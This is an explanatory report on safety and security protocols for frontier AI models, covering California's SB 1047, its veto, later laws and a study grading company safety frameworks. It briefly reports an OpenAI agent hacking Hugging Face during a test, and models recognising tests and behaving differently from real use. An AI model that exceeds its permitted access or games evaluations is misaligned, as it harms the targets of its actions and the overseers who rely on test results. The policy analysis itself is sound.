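# Safety and Security Protocols for Frontier AI Models and Their Derivatives

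## Where the safety and security protocol comes from and what it is

A safety and security protocol is a written set of technical and organisational rules that the developer of a very large AI model uses to manage the model's severe risks, from before training until after release. The rules also cover copies of the model that the developer or someone else later modifies. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, gave the term its exact meaning. The details of that definition still matter because they show what California's legislators cut when they took it up again the next year.

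### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of this kind is a mathematical function that uses a huge number of adjustable settings, called model weights, to turn an input, such as a question or a page of computer code, into an output. Section 22602 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training is the long first phase in which the developer runs vast amounts of data through the model and corrects the weights a little at a time. The trained model is stored as a set of files. Anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run and alter the model, even without the developer's permission, so a developer has to worry about theft and copying as well as how the model behaves.

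Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical texts, while someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

"Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the frontier keeps moving, a legislature that wants to regulate such models needs a measurable proxy for capability. SB 1047 used training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and the cost of that compute. An original model became a "covered model" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million, as reasonably estimated by the developer using average cloud prices at the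 start of training. A large enough fine-tune of a covered model counted as a new covered model. JD Supra, a legal news service, compared the threshold to the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

The bill defines a computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of theoretical capacity.

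Under the money test, cheaper hardware would have raised the effective compute threshold without a new vote. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the market price halves, the same run costs $50 million and the bill does not cover it, so a developer has to use twice the compute before any duty applies. At the outset the money test would have excluded little or nothing, since the law firm Akin Gump, in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), put the cost of training at the 10^26 threshold above $100 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

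The developer of a frontier model first plans its size, data and budget. It then trains the model, and staff and sometimes outsiders test what the model can do. The company often uses the model for its own tasks, such as writing code, before releasing it. For release, the developer can sell access to a model that stays on its own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer or others may later modify the model. The developer may eventually withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. These stages overlap, and testing in particular tends to start during training and continue after release.

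### The definition

Section 22602(o) of SB 1047 defines a safety and security protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols" that meet two criteria. The technical protocols include measures such as controls on who can access the model's weights. For the organizational protocols, the bill required the developer to make named senior staff responsible for compliance.

Under the life-cycle criterion, the developer uses the protocols to manage the risks of developing and operating covered models and their derivatives "across their life cycle". A derivative is, roughly, a copy of the model, whether or not someone has changed it or built it into other software. The definition also requires the protocols to manage the risk of "causing or enabling or potentially causing or enabling" the creation of derivatives. For example, if a developer publishes the weights of a model that behaves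 well in every test, others can fine-tune it to behave badly, and the developer's protocol has to address that possibility before it happens.

Under the other criterion, the compliance condition, the protocols must specify that compliance with them "is required in order to train, operate, possess, and provide external access to" the developer's models and derivatives. A document that met the life-cycle criterion but did not make those four activities conditional on following its precautions would not be a safety and security protocol under the bill.

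The definition only establishes what counts as a protocol. Section 22603 would have required a developer to implement one before starting to train a covered model and to ensure that it was "implemented as written". The bill listed topics that the protocol had to cover, but according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, developers could choose their own means, such as how to attain adequate cybersecurity.

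### From a fallback to the centre of the bill

Both criteria appear in nearly the same words in Wiener's first draft of 7 February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). However, that draft mentioned derivatives only as something a developer might enable, and its compliance condition applied only to the covered model. The final text included derivatives in both criteria, so a developer also had to manage the risks of operating them and make its handling of them depend on compliance.

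The rules on who needed a protocol changed far more over the spring and summer. The February draft exempted developers who could make a "positive safety determination". Before training, a developer had to consider whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability meant, in short, that the model would make it significantly easier to cause harm with mass-casualty weapons, hugely costly cyberattacks or comparable harms. A developer could also make the determination if its planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that clearly lacked such capabilities. It then certified the determination under penalty of perjury and could proceed without a protocol. Otherwise, it had to write a protocol, set up cybersecurity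 protections and be able to shut the model down, until tests on the finished model supported the determination.

The protocol was thus the fallback for models that nobody could clear in advance. The scheme relied on developers to vouch for the capabilities of models that did not exist yet, which was its weak point. Legislators seem to have seen this problem. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), by a hearing on 2 April the bill treated a developer who got the determination wrong in good faith as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

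The Senate passed the bill 32–1. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating the exemption for models judged safe in advance, which the bill by then called the "limited duty exemption". Once the Assembly made that change, the bill required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol before training. The bill had meanwhile come to cover fewer models. The February draft had no cost threshold, and it included models below the 10^26-operation threshold if they could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks as models above it. The June text had dropped that performance clause and added the $100 million minimum training cost.

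Several companies already had documents of this sort. Anthropic's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter of 23 July 2024 to the Assembly's appropriations committee, lists the AI company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the AGI Readiness Policy of a smaller developer, Magic. It adds that 16 companies had committed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. The policies generally called for testing each new generation of models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and tightening safeguards when a model crossed a set threshold. Anthropic found the bill's protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to these policies. This is fair for the testing and the safeguards, but the companies had adopted their policies voluntarily, and no statute required them to comply.

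Anthropic did not support the July version of the bill. It wanted the state to require developers to publish a protocol and to punish them for lying about it, but not to prescribe or enforce the contents, because it thought the science was too young. Anthropic's own policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product launch. The August amendments met some of Anthropic's requests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, describes the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers now owed "reasonable care" against critical harm, the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of "reasonable assurance". The quality of a developer's protocol became one factor in judging that care. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office that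 would have received the protocols. Developers instead had to publish their protocols with redactions and send a copy to the Attorney General. Civil penalties now applied only to violations by developers that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments kept the list of what a protocol must cover and the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, which Anthropic had wanted extended to 15 days.

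This was enough for Anthropic to cautiously support the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) summarised a further letter in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted the protocols among the bill's advantages. He argued that some companies had no such policy or were vague about theirs, and that nothing protected the public from misleading claims about these policies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they worried it would hamper innovation, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Elon Musk gave it guarded support.

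By then the text had gone through ten amended versions, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15.

### The veto

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), sent to the State Senate, he objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to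 "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He thought any solution had to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

The bill's text supports his point about small models. A state agency could revise the compute thresholds from 2027 on, but the $100 million floor could change only with inflation or by a new act of the legislature, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. The February draft's clause on similar performance would have covered some of those models, though probably not the specialised ones that worried him. His complaint about basic functions is less convincing. The harms SB 1047 addressed come from what a model can do, and a model that could help someone build a biological weapon can do so through the same chat window that other people use to draft letters. Sorting models by the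 setting in which customers use them would also do little about stolen weights.

Newsom still wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted," and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes would help the state develop workable rules.

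The working group that the governor convened published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put the group's recommendations into law. As amended in July 2025, SB 53 still used the name "safety and security protocol". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), gave the new definition as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition opens with the same words as the 2024 one but drops the compliance condition and the references to the life cycle and to derivatives. The enacted version of SB 53 replaced the name with "frontier AI framework", and New York's RAISE Act, a statute on the same subject, made the same change.

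## What the written protocol must contain

Section 22603(a)(3) of SB 1047 lists nine elements, lettered (A) to (I), that a safety and security protocol had to contain. Without this list, the bill's definition of a protocol would have been easy to satisfy. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi jokes that Meta could have met the definition with a page saying that the company laughs at safety and security, as long as the page also required the company to follow it.

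### The nine elements

Element (A) requires the developer to specify protections and procedures that, "if successfully implemented", would meet its duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model or derivative that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A reader can apply this test before any training begins by assuming that staff carry out every measure perfectly and asking whether that would amount to reasonable care. Without (A), a developer could write a precise protocol made up of trivial precautions and follow it exactly.

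Under element (B), the developer's requirements must be objective, and detailed enough that the developer or a third party can readily tell whether people followed them. Company documents often fall short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents that twelve AI companies had published and found that most set thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning a meaningful increase in what someone can do with the model's help. Two people can disagree about whether the same test result meets such a threshold. A requirement can satisfy (B) without a number, though. If the head of security must sign before release, for example, anyone with the file can check for the signature.

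Element (C) requires the developer to identify a testing procedure for assessing, with reasonable care, whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure takes safeguards into account "as appropriate". If a model stays on the developer's machines, it makes sense to test it together with the filters that screen its answers, but someone who downloads published weights can run them without the filters. Without a testing procedure, a developer would not know whether its protections were needed or sufficient.

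Element (D) requires the developer to describe in detail how its tests assess the risks of post-training modifications, such as fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards. Without this requirement, the developer could test only the product it plans to sell. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 10% or less on explaining how later enhancements affect their capability assessments.

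Element (E) covers the possibility that someone uses the model to modify models, or to create another covered model, in a way that could lead to critical harm. A model with little knowledge of weapons might still be good enough at programming to strip the safeguards from a copy of a more dangerous model, and a test limited to weapons knowledge would miss this. OpenAI has published one of the few measurable thresholds for a related capability, which Stelling and colleagues quote. The threshold is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months.

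Element (F) describes how the developer will fulfil all its obligations under the act. These include reporting safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, sending a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and running a channel for anonymous staff complaints. Most of this is administrative, but it matters in an emergency. If a company hasn't settled in advance who decides whether an incident is reportable, it can easily spend the 72 hours working that out.

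Element (G) requires the developer to describe how it intends to implement the safeguards and requirements in section 22603 itself, such as cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down. This overlaps with (F), and thezvi finds much of the list duplicative and presumes that the drafters were guarding against loopholes. Still, (G) adds to (A), because a developer can name a protection without explaining how to put it in place. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on its security infrastructure and names the encryption standards it uses, while xAI's states only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues scored Amazon's security measures at 74% and xAI's at 0%.

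In element (H), the developer describes the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, meaning that it stops training the model and stops running every copy it controls. It is better to settle these conditions early, because by the time a shutdown looks necessary, the people deciding will have customers and revenue to lose. xAI's framework leaves much open. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". (H) would have required more detail, but it did not set the conditions. A developer could have written extremely narrow ones, constrained only by the general standard of care in (A).

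Element (I) is the procedure for changing the protocol. Without one, a developer about to exceed its own threshold can move it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of cyber capability, and the final framework, published that August, no longer had them. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence without claiming to know the motive, and the draft was not binding. SB 1047 would have required xAI to write down in advance how it could make such a change. It would also have required records and dates of revisions, but not reasons for them, which seems like an oversight.

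### Duties around the document

The senior staff whom the developer put in charge of compliance also had to monitor and report on how employees and contractors carried out the protocol. Without a designated person, responsibility tends to spread across teams that reorganise often. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have trouble judging such a dispute, but with a designated officer they would at least know whom to ask, whatever had happened to the team. When Stelling and colleagues assessed companies, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions, scored well.

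The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. Harm can come to light long after a release, and an investigator then needs the version in force when staff made the decision, so the records and dates of revisions matter. The rule suits a product that a company sells and later withdraws, but it is harder to apply in other cases. A model that a company uses only in-house may never be "made available" to anyone, so the text gives no obvious retention period for it. If a developer takes down the download page for its weights while other people's copies keep circulating, it is unclear whether the five years have started.

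The developer had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practice, and modify it if necessary. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and an unreleased model called Astra had neared the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The bill's yearly review is better read as a minimum, because a developer that waited for it would have been working from an outdated document for months.

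The developer had to publish the protocol conspicuously and could redact it only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. The Attorney General could request the full text, which the bill exempted from California's public records law. These grounds for redaction are sensible, but trade secrecy is a broad one. Among outsiders, only the Attorney General and, from 2026, the independent auditor whom the developer had to hire each year could have checked whether a redaction was justified. A developer that redacted its thresholds as trade secrets could have satisfied (B) in the full text even though the public could not check them.

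After a material change to the protocol, the developer had 30 days to publish an updated copy and send it to the Attorney General. An earlier version required developers to send updates to the planned Frontier Model Division within ten business days, a deadline that appears struck out in the amended text thezvi reproduces. With 30 days, a developer could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule the next day, and tell the public about the change four weeks later.

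### System cards, safety cases and statements of principle

AI companies publish several other kinds of safety document that people often confuse with protocols. One is the system card, also called a model card, which reports on a single model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes it as common practice to publish the results of pre-release tests in such a card, along with basic information about the model's training and limitations. A developer writes the protocol before training and the card after testing, so an outsider would look in the card for evidence that the developer followed the protocol. Stelling and colleagues left system cards out of their grading because a card may record something the company did only once, whereas a framework formally commits the company to keep doing it. Some models are released without a card, as Grok 4 was, even though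 xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

SB 1047 required a developer to record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and to keep those records. The developer had to do this before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill did not require a system card as such. Its final text also did not require the developer to publish the results, although thezvi summarises the requirement as a duty to publish them.

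A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments: the model lacks dangerous capabilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it has them, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A protocol makes no such argument about a finished model, but it can require one before the model advances. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar arrangement. The company has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to outsiders. The protocol sets the rule that no model advances without a review, while the reasoning in favour of a particular model goes in its safety case. The closest equivalent to a safety case in SB 1047 was part of the yearly statement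 of compliance, in which the developer had to assess the risk that following its protocol would still not be enough to prevent critical harm.

Statements of principle are looser than protocols. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company as saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. That is normal for a statement of aims, but if a company said its staff did not yet fully follow a protocol, it would be admitting a breach. A protocol also differs from the Model Spec in that it binds the people who build and run the models.

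### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a developer's protocol contains the sentence "We will test thoroughly before release." The sentence doesn't specify which test to run, what result would count as failing or who is responsible, so a company that spent one afternoon on testing could claim to have complied. A version that meets element (B) might read as follows, with the test, the office and all the numbers being illustrative:

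> Before each release to outsiders, the Chief Safety Officer has an independent laboratory run the Pathogen Assistance Test on the exact version the company plans to release, with its safeguards switched on. The laboratory gives the model 2,000 new requests for dangerous help. Two biologists from outside the company mark each answer using the test's scoring guide, and an answer counts as usable if either biologist marks it usable. The laboratory delivers the results at least 21 days before the planned release. If more than 10 answers (0.5%) are usable, the Chief Safety Officer cancels the release within 24 hours and informs the board. The company may repeat the test only after changing the model or its safeguards, and only with new requests.

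An outsider who knows nothing about biology can use this clause and the laboratory's report to check whether the company complied. They look for the date of the report, the number of usable answers and, if there were more than ten, the cancellation. The clause also gives the company less room to argue afterwards, because the laboratory tests the exact version planned for release and good results from an earlier, less dangerous version do not count.

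The number of requests matters as much as the threshold. A model that gives usable answers to 1% of such requests, twice the limit, would produce about 20 usable answers on average in a test of 2,000 requests. If the requests are independent, it would pass, with ten or fewer usable answers, only about 1% of the time. In a test of 200 requests with one usable answer allowed, which is the same 0.5% limit, the same model would pass about 40% of the time. If the company could also repeat this shorter test as often as it liked, three attempts would give the model a 79% chance of passing at least once, which is why the clause restricts repeats. A company could still make a trivial change and try again, so a stricter clause would require the laboratory to publish every attempt.

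The public version would omit the requests. Publishing them would give readers a list of dangerous questions and let the developer train its model to refuse exactly those, so the public-safety ground for redaction clearly covers them. The threshold, the deadline and the officer could be published without these risks.

The clause would have gone further than any company commitment in the documents that Stelling and colleagues graded. No company scored above 10% on numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse. As an example of such a standard, Stelling and colleagues give a rule that attempts to get around the safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time.

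### How companies' own documents score

The twelve companies in the study had kept their promise from the AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at or with the organisation SaferAI, graded each framework on 65 criteria. They took these from a risk-management scheme that adapts the practices of aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, which are identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each criterion has a checklist and its own weight. A framework that does not mention the matter gets 0%, partial coverage gets 25%, and exemplary treatment gets 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance,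 after which two more reviewed everything for consistency. Their scores, in per cent, were:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
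| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Median | 18 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 |
| Best of all combined | 54 | 75 | 54 | 47 | 39 |

The last row is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. This is the most useful number in the study, because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already published it.

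Some of the weakest areas are ones that other parts of a protocol depend on. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on processes for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and none committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. But ten scored at least 50% on having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, which is close to SB 1047's main requirements.

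These percentages measure documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents say. Companies also get credit for having a commitment, so one could score well by defining a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. Grading on the scale involves judgement, so the study publishes its reasons for all 780 scores to let readers check them. SaferAI also helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, to write the framework that came third, a conflict of interest that the study discloses. Rankings depend heavily on what the grader counts. AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like research output, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas here Meta scores a point higher than Google DeepMind because its written commitments are more explicit.

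The general picture is probably still right despite these problems. Bengio and colleagues also found that the companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, and that there are no standardised external audits of compliance.

Some frameworks became vaguer during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts try to break its safeguards, a practice called external red-teaming. By August it had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at substantially accelerating AI research, such as doubling the 2020–2024 rate, but its next version referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can reflect honest learning, but neither company published a rationale that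 would let outsiders judge whether these edits did.

Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3 replaced it in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, this time with a long public explanation. OpenAI's 33% is for the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. That September, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, although OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time.

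### Does detail invite box-ticking?

Staff who have a checklist tend to focus on completing it, so a company can end up with complete files and a dangerous model. The files may even make matters worse by reassuring everyone. AI testing is especially vulnerable to this problem because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly identify certain tasks as tests and behave differently than in similar real use. A model that recognised the laboratory's 2,000 requests as a test could refuse them all and help a real user the next day, and the company would still have complied fully with the rewritten clause. Outside review does not necessarily solve the problem. Under the graded version of its policy, Anthropic committed to roughly annual third-party reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

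SB 1047 went some way towards meeting this objection. It set no state checklist, and thezvi argues that its flexible standard of reasonable care is better than the alternatives, which are a government checklist, a panel of official experts, or strict liability, under which a developer is liable for harm however careful it was. Completing and following a protocol would not have been a full defence, because a developer also had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures". In judging that care, a court would have weighed the quality of the protocol and how faithfully the developer followed it, but neither would have been conclusive. A developer whose staff knew that the model was gaming a test could not have relied on the result.

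Vague documents are also no cure for box-ticking. "We will test thoroughly" is the easiest box of all to tick.

A weak point in the reply is that somebody has to judge quality. One factor for the court was whether a protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models. The median framework scores 18%, so a protocol could be comparable and still be poor. Several companies already define acceptable risk partly by what competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry.

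How much detail to require also depends on the subject. In governance, the best provisions already published add up to 75%, and other industries have decades of experience with risk officers and audits, so requiring a company to name the officer and the deadline carries little risk. In risk analysis, the best provisions add up to only 39%, and the methods for setting a good threshold may not exist yet. Numbers in that part of a protocol are partly guesses that the developer will have to revise, so the most important requirement there is that outsiders can see each revision and the reason for it.

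## Which harms count and how much risk is allowed

SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to address only critical harm. The protocol could have ignored bad medical advice or invented quotations, even though these can do a good deal of damage. Staff would have had to test for harms that met the bill's definition of critical harm, and some danger could have remained afterward as long as it did not amount to an "unreasonable risk".

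### The four classes of critical harm

The California Legislature defined critical harm as harm in any of four classes, lettered (A) to (D), that a covered model or derivative causes or "materially enables":

- (A) Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- (B) Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must have carried out the attacks or given precise instructions for them.
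- (C) A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Its conduct must lead to death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and it must be something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
- (D) Other grave harms to public safety and security are of comparable severity.

The $500 million figure, which would have risen with inflation from 2026, appears only in (B) and (C). The bill does not define "mass casualties", which matters most for (A) because it has no alternative dollar threshold. If a radiological weapon killed nobody but left a city centre unusable for years, the harm would fall outside (A), and a court would have to decide whether (D) covered it.

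Class (B) became narrower during the summer of 2024. The June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, counted any sufficiently damaging cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model caused or enabled. The final wording would probably exclude an attack in which the model only polished the attacker's phishing emails, because the model gave no precise instructions for the attack. Class (C) became broader. In June the model's conduct had to amount to a serious or violent felony, while the final text could also cover large-scale fraud.

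Under (C), the damage need not come from one event. If copies of a model stole $5,000 from each of 100,000 people, the damage would total $500 million, and a prosecutor could argue that this was critical harm. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles the conduct in (C), but it would count only if the casualties or the damage reached the level (C) requires.

### What the definition leaves out

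Harm does not count if it comes from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model or derivative. Before Wiener added the ordinary-person test in August 2024, a developer could have argued that anything in a specialist journal was public. Calvin gives the example of an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, and harm from such a synthesis still counts as critical harm under the amended text. The other source can be a smaller model that the bill doesn't cover but not a competitor's covered model, so two developers can't each excuse their own model by pointing to the other's. The exclusion applies only to information, so it would not help the developer of a model that itself carried out an attack using well-known techniques.

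Another exclusion applies when a model is built into other software but does not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. For example, if an attacker's program used a covered model only to translate its menus, the model's developer would not be responsible for the attack.

The last exclusion covers harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. Calvin gives the example of a malicious person who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. Because storing is on that list, a developer can be responsible when thieves copy the weights from a badly protected server, even if it never released them.

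According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges applying this last exclusion would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. That is a sensible reading, but the bill does not use that phrase or define "materially enabled".

### How other texts set the bar

The table compares SB 1047 with three other texts. The SB 53 entries follow AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in an online database of AI policy. The entries for New York's RAISE Act follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill before its later amendments. The EU entry follows Article 3 of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online.

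| Text | People | Money | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, in (B) and (C) only | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; comparable harms |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident | Expert-level help with the same weapons; autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; a model evading control |
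| RAISE Act, original text | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damage | The same weapons; autonomous crime |
| EU AI Act ("systemic risk") | No number | No number | Significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach, or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |

Under California's SB 53, a harm must reach one of the casualty or damage figures and also come about in one of the listed ways, such as help with weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* can mislead because it lists the figures alongside these ways, as if any one of them were enough.

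SB 53 and the original RAISE Act give clearer numbers than SB 1047, but they don't fully cover the harms in its class (B). Suppose a criminal gang follows a model's precise instructions and shuts down a power grid. SB 1047 counts the damage if it is large enough. The two later texts generally do not, because their provisions on crime require the model to act without meaningful human involvement. This omission is odd, since the damage is the same whether or not a person was supervising the model.

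The original RAISE Act also limited when a developer could be held responsible for harm that another person inflicts. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The other person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and something that a different design, better security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. The word "probable" could exclude many cases, because any particular catastrophe is improbable even when a developer can easily foresee that someone might try to cause it.

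Under the EU definition, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A risk can therefore stop being systemic once newer models overtake the one that poses it, even if that model is as dangerous as before. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice must always assess four systemic risks, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Californian texts have no category for manipulation.

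### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Until August 2024, the bill required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce such a model.

Reasonable assurance concerns the result, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer runs every test known to specialists and finds nothing alarming, but after release a user discovers a dangerous capability that none of those tests could have revealed. The developer seems to have taken reasonable care, but would struggle to argue that its protocol had provided reasonable assurance. Calvin explains the change with such cases in mind, since models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

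IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* described the amendment as relaxing the bill's language. The amendment also gave courts a familiar standard, because reasonable care is well established in common law, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) noted. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic had wanted a bigger change, with the bill holding companies responsible for catastrophes they cause instead of enforcing rules in advance.

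The section-by-section summary explains an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives little guidance. American negligence law has a more useful formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

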